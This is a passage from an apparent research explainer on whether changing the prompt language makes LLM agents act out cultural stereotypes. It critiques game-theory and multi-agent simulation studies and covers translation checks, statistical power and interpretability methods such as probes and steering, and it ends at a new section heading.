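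Huynh and colleagues found almost no difference in cooperation between the languages for Mistral Large and the widest gap for GPT-4o, yet they conclude that English prompts produced substantially more cooperation in all three models. Each average comes from only six to ten runs.

The researchers' cultural explanation reverses between the two games. For the public goods game, they suggest that English prompts may activate ideas of fairness and reciprocity, while Vietnamese prompts may lead to more self-interested play. In the appendix on the prisoner's dilemma, they instead associate English with competition and Vietnamese with community.

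A fixed belief about Vietnamese speakers can't predict that they will be the most cooperative players, nearly the least cooperative players and the faster free riders. Community-minded people might be generous to a single partner but quick to withdraw from a group with free riders, which would reconcile the two results, but that was not the prediction.

### The same game in newer models

*More at Stake* returns to the prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Arabic and Mandarin Chinese. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every penalty by the same number, which changes the stakes but not which move is better. The paper's first version, from January 2026, covered 1,800 games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Results in Vietnamese and English hardly differed. The researchers labelled 26% of agents in both languages as always cooperating, and 24% in Vietnamese and 25% in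 English as always defecting. Arabic and Chinese had more agents in both categories, and French had the fewest constant defectors, at 18%. The researchers called the effect of language "linguistic-cultural priming".

The revised version covers 12,000 games with six newer models, each playing against itself. The penalties were set at ten scales, from a hundredth to a thousand times their normal size. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the normal scale, with each model's figures based on 40 games each. The last row is the simple average of the six models.

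| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 37% | 26% | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86% | 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 78% | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 65% | 57% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42% | 37% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 88% | 80% | 99% | 54% | 84% |
| Average | 66% | 59% | 60% | 57% | 63% |

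Some of these gaps are large. Chance would typically move a single figure by about 4 percentage points, so it can't explain the gap between 26% and 69% in Claude Haiku 4.5. But the effect of a language varied by model. Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese and most in Chinese, while Grok did the opposite. Compared with English, Vietnamese lowered cooperation in three models and raised it in the other three.

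Even the average cooperation rates depend on which models are included. English ranks first only because of GPT-5.4 Nano. Without that model, agents cooperated 66% of the time in Arabic and 62% in English. A study of one or two models could support almost any ranking of cultures.

Huynh and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the variation in cooperation across five of the models and all ten scales. Differences between the models accounted for 45%. Language effects shared by the models accounted for 1.5%, and language effects that differed between models accounted for 17%.

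Developers train most models on much of the same web text, so a stereotype that is widespread in human writing should push most models in the same direction and show up mainly in the 1.5%. Models may have learned different stereotypes about the same people. If so, a researcher could not predict how a model will play from what people believe about Vietnamese speakers, and would first have to measure what that model associates with them.

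The effect of language also changed with the stakes. At a hundredth of the normal penalties, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 75% of the time in French and 45% in English. At the normal scale, it cooperated 55% of the time in French and 86% in English. For a stereotype about the French or the English to explain this, it would have to reverse when the penalty for mutual cooperation rises from 0.02 years to 2. In the first version, the researchers wrote that French agents keep their cooperative norms whatever the stakes, which they called "cultural inertia". In the new games, however, Grok's cooperation in French ranged from 46% to 100%, depending on the scale of the penalties.

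### Maximising a prison sentence

The revised version no longer attributes differences between languages to culture, mainly because of a flaw in the prompts. FAIRGAME's published Arabic and Chinese templates list the results as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. Huynh and colleagues kept this wording to match the original protocol. They therefore treat the five prompts as different stimuli and do not attribute gaps in cooperation to language alone.

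The flaw matters because maximising the numbers reverses the game's incentives. Against a partner who defects, an agent gets 10 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. Against a partner who cooperates, it gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If higher numbers are better, "cooperating" is the selfish choice in both cases, and two agents help each other by both "defecting". A model that followed the Arabic instruction literally and maximised only its own score would therefore look perfectly cooperative in the results. The 2025 paper also ranks these penalties as if they were rewards.

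Other studies that used the same Arabic or Chinese templates may have the same problem. However, this flaw does not explain every difference between languages. The English, French and Vietnamese templates do not have it, yet of these three languages, Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese and Grok cooperated most in Vietnamese. Smaller differences in wording might be responsible, or the models may interpret the same story differently.

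Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time when the prompt said "You are cooperative" and 80% when it said "You are selfish". The researchers suspect that the model took "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators instead of the partner in crime. The same reversal would occur if the model treated the penalties as rewards. Because an instruction to be cooperative can have the opposite effect, a higher rate of "cooperation" in some language is poor evidence that the model has become community-minded.

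### Ten agents under pressure

A two-option game leaves little room for cultural differences to appear. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment), the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) studied open-ended conversation instead. In each simulation, ten agents with different names, ages and jobs spend seven days in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the events escalate from minor friction to coerced intimacy, punishment of those who resist and enforced silence.

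Fukui gave 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the agents a safety instruction that told them to refuse to take part in coercion and to protect vulnerable people. As this share increased, an index of "collective pathology" fell steadily in English but rose in Japanese.

Fukui reports the size of these changes as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a small correction for sample size. In Japanese, the average index was −0.521 with no instructed agents and 1.001 with ten. Dividing the difference of 1.522 by the spread of about 1.92 gives 0.79, which the correction reduces to 0.771. In English, g was −1.844, a much larger change in the other direction.

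The English result is fairly solid, but the Japanese one is not. Each average comes from 15 runs, and the data are consistent with a true Japanese effect anywhere from 0.06, which is almost nothing, to 1.92. The abstract describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered, with hypotheses recorded before the data came in, but according to the methods section this study was exploratory. None of the four hypotheses from its pilot predicted a reversal. Fukui later repeated the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. The English effect appeared across the models, but the Japanese reversal appeared in only one. A reversal caused by a general property of Japanese, or of stereotypes about Japanese people, should not depend on the model in this way.

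### Harmony in Japanese

One finding does resemble a familiar stereotype. In Japanese, about 89% of the agents' protective remarks appealed to group harmony, such as by calling for everyone to support each other. In English, 41% did, and agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change of procedure. Fukui argues that this explains the reversal, because the safety instruction makes Japanese-language agents call for harmony, which leaves the abuse unchallenged.

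The figures support only part of this argument. The share of harmony appeals was 89.4% when no agent had the safety instruction and 89.2% when all of them did. The instruction increased the amount of protective speech the agents produced, but it did not make that speech more "Japanese".

Fukui also used separate casts of characters for the two languages, so language was not the only cue. The Japanese simulations include people with names such as Takeshi. A model that writes dialogue for Takeshi in a Japanese facility is portraying a Japanese person, so drawing on ideas about how Japanese people talk may be part of the task. The safety instruction was always in English, as system prompts often are in practice, so it matched the language of the conversation only in the English simulations.

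In a follow-up, Fukui told the agents to address individuals by name instead of speaking about the group. If harmony talk were the cause, reducing it should have lowered the index. The ratio of individual to group references rose about sevenfold, but the harmony share fell only to 85.8%. Agents still appealed to harmony while using names, as in "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together". The average index rose from −0.12 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Because harmony talk fell so little, the experiment neither confirms nor rules out the explanation.

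### What the pathology index counts

Fukui built the index from three counts:

pathology = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Here z is how many standard deviations a run is above or below the average. Suppose a group uses an average amount of sexual content and protective speech, but writes down private thoughts at a rate 2 standard deviations above average. Its pathology score is 2 + 0 − 0 = 2, which is worse than most groups' scores even though its members treat each other no worse.

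A program finds private thoughts by looking for text in parentheses or between asterisks. It finds the other two kinds of content with word lists, each containing about 30 to 40 words per language. These counts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 200 remarks, but the word lists don't distinguish taking part from objecting, so an agent that names a sexual act to refuse it may add to the pathology score. Text in parentheses can also be a stage direction or an ordinary aside rather than a private thought.

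The weight on private thoughts determined whether the index rose or fell. In a larger study with 1,174 runs of Llama 3.3 70B, Fukui compared 16 languages. Another language model had translated the materials, and no native speaker had reviewed them. When all ten agents had the safety instruction, the index fell in eight languages and rose in the other eight. The two groups differed significantly only in how the instruction changed private thoughts, not in how it changed sexual content or protective speech.

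This result is much narrower than the word "pathology" suggests. In half of the languages, the safety instruction led agents to put more text in parentheses or asterisks. Fukui interprets this as withdrawal into inner conflict, but it may partly reflect how people write thoughts and stage directions in each language. For the eight languages in which the index rose, the overall trend was indistinguishable from zero once Fukui included runs with three, five and seven instructed agents. The instruction mostly failed to lower the index in these languages, but there is little evidence that it did harm across the group.

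### Do cultural scores predict the split?

The results in the 16 languages do not fit the stereotype of a collectivist East and an individualist West. The index rose most in Dutch, Italian and French, by 1.87, 1.52 and 1.23. The Netherlands, Italy and France are among the more individualist countries on Geert Hofstede's widely used scale. The index fell in Russian and Turkish, although Russia and Turkey score about as low on individualism as Japan and the Arab countries. Fukui acknowledges that individualism does not predict whether the index rises or falls in a language.

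Fukui finds more promise in *power distance*, Hofstede's measure of how far people accept that power is unequal. Its correlation with the simulation results was 0.474 (p = 0.064), just short of the usual standard for significance. With 16 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.785. Fukui had registered a looser criterion, a correlation above 0.3, after seeing a correlation of 0.563 in the first half of the experiment. Two unrelated measures would pass that criterion about one time in eight.

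The abstract links power distance to the split between languages in which pathology fell and those in which it did not. The correlation is actually with a different measure, the *dissociation index*:

dissociation = z(private thoughts) + z(protective speech) − z(sexual content)

Fukui intended this dissociation index to capture agents that say the right things without acting on them, but it doesn't measure action. The index goes up even if a safety instruction works perfectly and agents defend each other more and produce less sexual content. It rose with the share of instructed agents in 15 of the 16 languages, roughly as one would expect from an instruction to protect people. A correlation between the index and power distance could mean that agents speak up more in the languages of hierarchical societies, which would not fit the stereotype of deference.

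## Telling stereotypes from misunderstanding, wording and chance

An agent that haggles harder in Marwari than in Hindi may be following the stereotype of Marwaris as traders. It may also have misread the offers, slipped into another language or received a translation that was worded more strongly or weakly than the original. Perhaps it responded more to the name "Marwari" than to the language, or it followed ordinary manners, or its answers varied by chance. These explanations predict different results, so an experiment can distinguish most of them.

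### Misunderstanding

An agent that understands the language poorly should make more mistakes, and most mistakes reduce its own profit. A seller who misreads an offer of 54 as 45 turns down a good price, and one who forgets the price limit may sell at a loss. Confused agents should therefore do worse in both roles, and their prices should vary more, whereas a shrewd trader should do better than usual. The simplest way to check comprehension is to give a fresh copy of the model the same rules in the same language and ask it questions with one right answer, such as "What do you gain if you sell for 47?" Questioning the agent that plays the game might change how it plays.

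Researchers should ask these questions in English too. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models in 12 languages and found that they consistently did better in several Romance languages than in English, even though some of those languages had less training text.

Models do not reliably report which languages they know, so their ability has to be tested. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which languages they knew, using 20 different phrasings. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the phrasing. The researchers then gave the models tasks in 203 languages and allowed them to refuse. On most tasks the models answered at least 94% of the time, although many answers were wrong. An agent that cannot follow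 a negotiation in Marwari will therefore probably continue negotiating rather than refuse.

Understanding a language and writing it need separate tests. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model that knows Spanish and Portuguese well might follow an instruction in Mirandese, a minority language of Portugal, but write it badly. Such an agent could understand every offer but confuse its opponent with its replies.

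Some language problems affect agents in particular. In *BabelArena* (2026), a test of agents in many languages, errors in using tools and in controlling the sequence of steps made up a larger share of failures in lower-resource languages. In Tamil, for example, agents gave tools information in the wrong language. Low-resource languages also required more *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On one set of tasks, the fixed part of the input took 1.89 to 2.51 times as many tokens as in English, compared with 1.14 to 1.31 times in high-resource languages. If an experimenter sets the same token limit for every language, agents have less room to negotiate in low-resource languages and may reach fewer deals for that reason alone.

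Poor fluency can also look like prejudice when agents judge each other. In a small demonstration by Mukherjee and colleagues, seven agents built on one model worked together on exam questions. Their accuracy was 75.0% when they all used English and 67.5% when they used different languages. The agents also scored each other's answers, and nearly all gave low scores to those working in Quechua and isiZulu. Bad answers could explain those scores, but they less easily explain why agents working in Greek and Turkish marked each other down by about one standard deviation compared with agents working in Western European languages. The researchers call these patterns anecdotal. A proper test would be to translate one answer into every language and have the agents score each version.

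### The wrong language

If agents slip into Hindi during a Marwari game, the experiment partly compares Hindi with Hindi. A real effect of the language should then be weaker in conversations with more slips. Researchers can check this by identifying the language of every turn.

Characters from the wrong script are easy to count. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) counted them for several commercial models and found stray Latin characters in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses and 5.07% of Qwen3-235B's. But this method can't detect a slip from Marwari into Hindi, because both use Devanagari. Detecting that would take a program trained on both languages. The program that Sinha and colleagues used covers 22 Indian languages, probably the 22 listed in the Indian constitution. Marwari is not on that list, so the program would probably have labelled even perfect Marwari as another language.

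Agents probably slip out of Marwari most when the negotiation is difficult, so dropping the games with slips would leave Marwari games that are easier than the Hindi games used for comparison. It is safer to keep every game in the main analysis and report the fully Marwari games separately.

### Translation and manners

Even professional translations can differ in meaning. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found that the English version of an international survey refers to "having casual sex", the German version to "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. If a model answers more disapprovingly in German, the reason may be the different wording.

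If the wording of one translation causes the effect, the effect should not appear with a different translation into the same language. An experimenter can test this by commissioning two independent Marwari translations. If prices differ as much between the two as between Marwari and Hindi, the experiment has not shown an effect of language.

Back-translation is a cheaper check. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, had a program produce 32 translations of each question and translate each one back into English four times. They chose a version whose back-translations stayed close to the original. Their main results held when they repeated the analysis with only the closest matches. But only 139 of 600 Japanese questions passed this stricter check, compared with 463 in Spanish, so it leaves the least data for the languages that are hardest to translate into.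 A general measure of similarity can also miss an error in one crucial word. The prisoner's dilemma prompts that listed penalties but told agents to maximise their reward might well have passed. Someone asked to read the prompt and say what the player should aim for would be more likely to notice the problem.

If politeness conventions cause the differences between languages, greetings, forms of address and perhaps the number of turns should change, but the price may not. The same changes should appear in neighbouring languages with the same customs, whatever their speakers' reputation. The experimenter can test whether manners affect the bargaining by letting the agents write as usual but passing only the numbers to the opponent. If the price difference disappears, the opponent was responding to the words. If it remains, the agents are making different offers, and manners alone are a less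 likely explanation.

### The name and the language

The German dialect study found that naming a dialect usually produced more bias than quoting it. Other experiments also show that a name and a language have different effects, but the name's effect is not always larger.

Won and Hu gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about relationships, friends, family and work from an online forum. The models answered in ordinary English, in English as a "native speaker" of one of 12 languages, or in that language itself. They then chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as compromise. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in ordinary English, 32.3% as a supposed native speaker and 28.8% in the language itself, so using the language made more difference than the native-speaker label.

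In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that stating the user's country changed the advice of all three models tested more than changing the prompt's language did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or the language of the user's country, and some added a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models rated how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5. However, the study measured both effects against a single American baseline, so they partly reflect differences between countries.

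A cleaner comparison keeps the country label and changes only the language. Claude's advice was 0.144 points less individualist in the user's language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.139 points more individualist. If the languages activated the same stereotype of group-minded speakers in both models, the two models' advice should have moved in the same direction. Even these differences are uncertain, because their p-values of 0.017 and 0.034 both rise to about 0.051 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing three models.

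Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Telling a model to answer as a Turkish person, for example, brought its answers closer to those of people in Turkey than asking the questions in Turkish did. Doing both brought the answers no closer than giving the instruction in English.

The form of the label matters too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared prompts that gave the user's country, told the model to play someone from that country, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. The framing had a large effect on how well the answers matched human ones. The prompts "You are a Marwari", "Your customer is a Marwari" and "How would a Marwari bargain?" therefore test different things.

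A language can also have a narrow effect without any change of label. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026), a model decided which of a fixed set of people in the United States would know each other. It grouped people by religion much more when prompted in Hindi than in English, but by politics about equally in English, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. General confusion about the Hindi prompt should have affected both kinds of grouping. The result could come from a stereotype about Hindi speakers, or from how often Hindi texts discuss religion.

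### Chance and unstable tests

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 choose emojis for tweets five times each, with settings meant to limit randomness. More than half of the tweets got inconsistent answers. An experimenter can measure this variation by running two batches of identical Hindi games. A gap between Hindi and Marwari could easily be chance unless it is clearly larger than the gap between the two Hindi batches.

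Small changes in format can have larger effects than chance. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys. So a difference that looks cultural may come from the format of the questions.

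Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to choose between people from two countries, it favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When it could answer "no preference", it always did. Forced choices, like those in the German dialect study, can therefore exaggerate how often a model would act on a preference. The model may still have a preference that developers trained it not to state. Bargaining falls between a forced choice and one that allows "no preference", because the agent doesn't have to rank communities but does have to name a price, which a weak association could affect.

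Some of the changes that Khan and colleagues tested were not trivial. In an experiment with job application letters, for example, they asked models to give reasons before rating a letter. Thinking about reasons can properly change a person's or a model's judgement. They recommend preregistering cultural tests and do not conclude that such tests are worthless.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, followed up this work by separating chance from wording. They asked 12 models ten survey questions, repeating one prompt ten times and also trying 30 different prompts. For each model and question, they calculated

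noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures how much the model's answers vary between identical runs, σ_prompt how much they vary between prompts, and σ_culture how much the models' average answers differ from one another. If these were 0.4, 0.8 and 1, for example, the ratio would be (0.4 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, a single answer is weak evidence of how one model differs from the rest.

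The ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases (49 of 117). Every model that answered enough questions still leaned towards the values of Western, English-speaking countries, as earlier research had found. But changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries.

The figure of 42% is probably too high. Independent sources of variation partly cancel out, so researchers usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In the invented example, this gives √(0.4² + 0.8²), or 0.89, which is below the limit. The ratio can also be high just because the models agree, which makes σ_culture small. Averaging over many wordings can also measure a model's position much more precisely than a single answer does. Nguyen and Ahmad used only English, so their results do not show how much instability another language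 would add.

Stable survey answers also would not establish how an agent bargains. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Shen and colleagues that the values models express in tests correlate only weakly with what they do in realistic scenarios.

A behavioural experiment can include a test of how stable the model's behaviour is. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* by rescaling the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma. Rescaling should not affect a rational player who cares only about the penalties, so any change in play shows how easily irrelevant details sway the model. In the haggling game, the experimenter could multiply every amount by ten. If that moves prices, relative to the limits, as much as using Marwari does, the effect of Marwari is not remarkable.

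### Building the experiment

A good experiment varies the language independently of whether the prompt names the community. The agents play in either Hindi or Marwari, and in half of the games in each language, the prompt adds that the agent comes from a Marwari family. In the other half, it says "a local family", so that the prompts are equally long. No prompt tells the agent to act "accordingly". To get the agents to use Marwari without naming the language, the experimenter can write the rules in Marwari and tell the agents to reply in the same language.

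The table shows invented average prices for the four versions.

| | Community not named | Community named |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | H₀ = 48 | H₁ = 52 |
| Marwari | M₀ = 49 | M₁ = 55 |

The effect of the language is its average effect with and without the name:

language effect = ½ × [(M₀ − H₀) + (M₁ − H₁)] = ½ × (1 + 3) = 2

The effect of the label is its average effect in the two languages:

label effect = ½ × [(H₁ − H₀) + (M₁ − M₀)] = ½ × (4 + 6) = 5

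The *interaction* is how much more the label matters in Marwari than in Hindi:

interaction = (M₁ − M₀) − (H₁ − H₀) = 6 − 4 = 2

The language alone raised the price by 1, the name alone raised it by 4, and using them together added another 2. A study that compared only the top left and bottom right of the table would wrongly report that Marwari raised the price by 7.

These results would show that the name matters, but the trader stereotype might not be the reason, since mentioning any small community could raise prices. The experimenter therefore repeats the games with Mewari, the related language whose speakers have no such reputation. If "a Mewari family" raises the Hindi price from 48 to 49 (also an invented figure), only 3 of the 4 coins are specific to Marwaris. If games in Mewari without the name average 49, the same as in Marwari, there is no sign that the language itself activates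 the stereotype.

This comparison works only if the model understands Marwari and Mewari equally well and associates trade with one community but not the other. The experimenter has to test both assumptions in the same model. A model might also confuse the two names because they look alike, so adding a third community would help.

The experimenter must also preregister the predicted direction, for example that a seller from a Marwari family will get a higher price than one from a Mewari family. The preregistration should list the models, the number of games they will play and the rules for handling broken games.

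Reversing the roles is a stricter test, because a shrewd seller raises the price and a shrewd buyer lowers it. If the Hindi price is 52 when the seller is Marwari and 45 when the buyer is, the pattern fits shrewdness. If the prices are 52 and 51, the name may just make agents write larger numbers. The experimenter puts the name only in one agent's private instructions, where the opponent can't see it, so the test also measures how that agent behaves rather than how its opponent treats it.

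Another task should offer no advantage to shrewd players. For example, two agents could earn the same reward if they name the same meeting place. The trader stereotype should not affect how often they succeed, so a sharp fall in success when the instructions are in Marwari would suggest that the model misunderstood them.

### How many games, and how many models

In the revised ultimatum game, acceptance was about 93% in English and 85% in Gujarati. To plan an experiment that can detect such a fall, a researcher usually accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of games needed in each language is

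n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0651 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 236. A slightly more exact formula gives 239, so the experiment needs about 240 independent games per language.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more games. A fall from 93% to 89%, for example, requires about 800 games per language. Detecting an interaction takes roughly twice as many games per version as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and it requires four versions instead of two.

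Sinha and colleagues ran 360 ultimatum games per language, 30 for each of 12 pairings of only four models. Repeating a pairing shows more precisely how those two models behave together, but it doesn't show whether other models would behave the same way.

For a simple case in which M models each play R games in both languages, the uncertainty about the average language effect is

variance = τ² ÷ M + 2σ² ÷ (M × R)

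Here τ is how much the true effect differs between models, and σ is how much single games vary. More runs reduce only the σ term. Suppose, as an invented example, that Gujarati lowers acceptance by 20, 10, 2 and 0 percentage points in four models, and that the researchers have measured each effect perfectly. The average fall is 8 points, but the 95% range for the average across similar models runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 6, and only testing more models would narrow it.

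Running more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has any effect, the chance of at least one in k independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 26% for six tests and 64% for 20. Sinha and colleagues list 78 comparisons across their three games, which would produce about four false alarms on average without correction. Correcting all 78 together, instead of six at a time, would be stricter, but the lower acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi would remain significant. The p-value for Punjabi, 0.0045, is the twelfth smallest, so its corrected value is 0.0045 × 78 ÷ 12, or about 0.03. The small number of models and the extra line in the prompt are better reasons to doubt that finding than the number of tests.

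### When the language is small

Many of these checks depend on people who know the language well, and small languages have few translators. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté wanted first-language speakers to correct every translation, which limited them to 11 widely used languages. Even so, they relied on volunteers, some of whom had no training in translation. Marwari would need more than one translator, because with only one, nobody could separate the translator's choices from the effects of the language.

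Marwari also has no single standard spelling, so two good translators may spell the same word differently, and a model may recognise only one of the spellings. A language identifier may also mistake a spelling close to Hindi for Hindi. The experimenter can run the games with two spellings and have speakers label a sample of the turns by hand to check the identifier's labels. Speakers can check a language model's labels in the same way. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers report whether they checked such a model's performance in each language they used it for.

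There is also little human data to compare the agents with. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with survey answers from 90 societies. It repeated part of the test in the local languages of 16 of them, and the models still underestimated how much societies differ. But such surveys describe whole societies and don't cover how Marwari speakers haggle. Without a human baseline, an experiment can show that the name "Marwari" pushes an agent towards a stereotype, but not how far the agent's behaviour is from that of real traders.

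A baseline can also be misleading. Jeripity Venkata concluded that models reproduce an outdated image of Japan as group-minded, because their advice to Japanese users was less individualist than survey data suggested. The scale used ranked Japan as the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States. This was partly because Japanese people were accepting of divorce and not very religious, but neither is the same as putting oneself before the group.

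Speakers should therefore help decide what counts as a stereotype. The British raters in the story experiment could easily have missed one that is familiar in Jaipur. Researchers should also ask outsiders, who hold many of these beliefs. People elsewhere in India can say what they expect of a Marwari trader, and Marwari speakers can say which of those expectations are insulting, which are flattering and which describe ordinary bargaining. A merchant in Kolkata and a farmer near Jodhpur may well disagree, so researchers should ask both and report the disagreement. If they ask before the agents play, they can also use the answers to set their prediction.

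## What happens inside the model when the language changes

Experiments on prices and ratings compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also record the numbers the model computes in between, and change them to see whether the output changes. This tests stereotype activation more directly, because a stereotype that affects an offer must exist in some form inside the model before the model makes the offer.

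### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token in the prompt. Many experiments use the last token's hidden state because the model computes its next word from it.

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts something about a text from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, and a total above a set threshold counts as a "yes". To build a probe for "shrewd", a researcher collects hidden states from texts about shrewd and ordinary sellers, finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and tests the formula on new texts.

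*Steering* changes the hidden state while the model is running. A common method uses the difference between two averages:

v = (average state with the trait) − (average state without it)

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original state, h′ is the changed one, and α sets the strength of the push. Suppose a state has only two numbers, which average (4, 1) for shrewd sellers and (1, 1) for ordinary ones. Then v is (3, 0), and steering a state of (2, 5) with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 5). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. In *activation patching*, the researcher instead copies a state from one run of the model into another.

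These tools allow a precise definition of "activation". If switching an agent from Hindi to Marwari activates a stereotype, the representation of a trait such as "shrewd trader" should become stronger. Removing the increase should move the Marwari offers back towards the Hindi ones, and adding it to a Hindi game should move those offers towards the Marwari ones. A difference in hidden states alone is not enough, since any two prompts produce one.

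### Shared concepts and a late choice of language

Models share much of what they learn between languages, so a stereotype from English text could affect an agent through Marwari sentences alone. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a simplified copy of the model to break its activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Of the 27 features in the multilingual part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages.

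Features for "small" and "opposite" activated a concept of largeness, and other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. When they replaced the language features, the model gave an answer with the same meaning in a different language. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

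A trait learned from English text could therefore influence an agent that speaks another language. But finding an opposite is far simpler than bargaining, and all three languages have plenty of text. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not that they are typical.

The order in which a model determines meaning and language also matters. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied internal states between translation tasks that Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, did well and tasks it did badly. At layers 15 and 16, a state from a successful translation into English switched the output to English, regardless of which text the state came from. The copied state began to carry over content at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying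 a state from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. The model selected a specific language other than English only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

If bargaining works like translation, an agent may compute much of its offer before it selects the Marwari words. Any stereotype would then have to come from the agent's input, such as the name "Marwari" or the earlier turns, rather than from writing in Marwari.

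### Neurons for languages and cultures

Some of a model's *neurons*, single units within a layer, respond mainly to certain languages. Related languages share many of them. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that about 25% of the neurons active in Japanese tasks are also active in Chinese ones, and that switching off one language's neurons harms performance in the other. Marwari is much closer to Hindi than Japanese is to Chinese, so switching off "Marwari neurons" would probably damage an agent's Hindi as well. Adjusting a single neuron is not an alternative, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found none that controls the output language.

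*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) found that Arabic dialects also form clusters in hidden states, and that these clusters match the dialects' geography. Steering only the first 10 to 20 tokens was enough to keep one model in the chosen dialect.

For stereotypes, it matters more whether a model separates a culture from its language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) used Wikipedia articles in six languages to look for language neurons, and material such as proverbs, survey statements and literature from the six matching cultures to look for culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not language neurons. Setting a culture's neurons to zero made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting text from that culture, and the neurons that were not language neurons accounted for about three quarters of this effect.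 Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect.

The separation may be less clean than it appears from these figures, because the cultural material also included slang, dialects and polite phrases, which are rare in Wikipedia. A neuron that responds to informal Danish could therefore count as a neuron for Danish culture. The method also affects where researchers find such neurons. Namazifard and Galke found them mostly in the upper layers and found none that served every culture. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and Bollegala, 2025) used a different scoring method and found them mostly in the lower and middle layers, including some that served cultures in general. Cultural knowledge, such as knowing Danish proverbs, is also different from holding a stereotype about Danes.

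### Cultural knowledge that needs a cue

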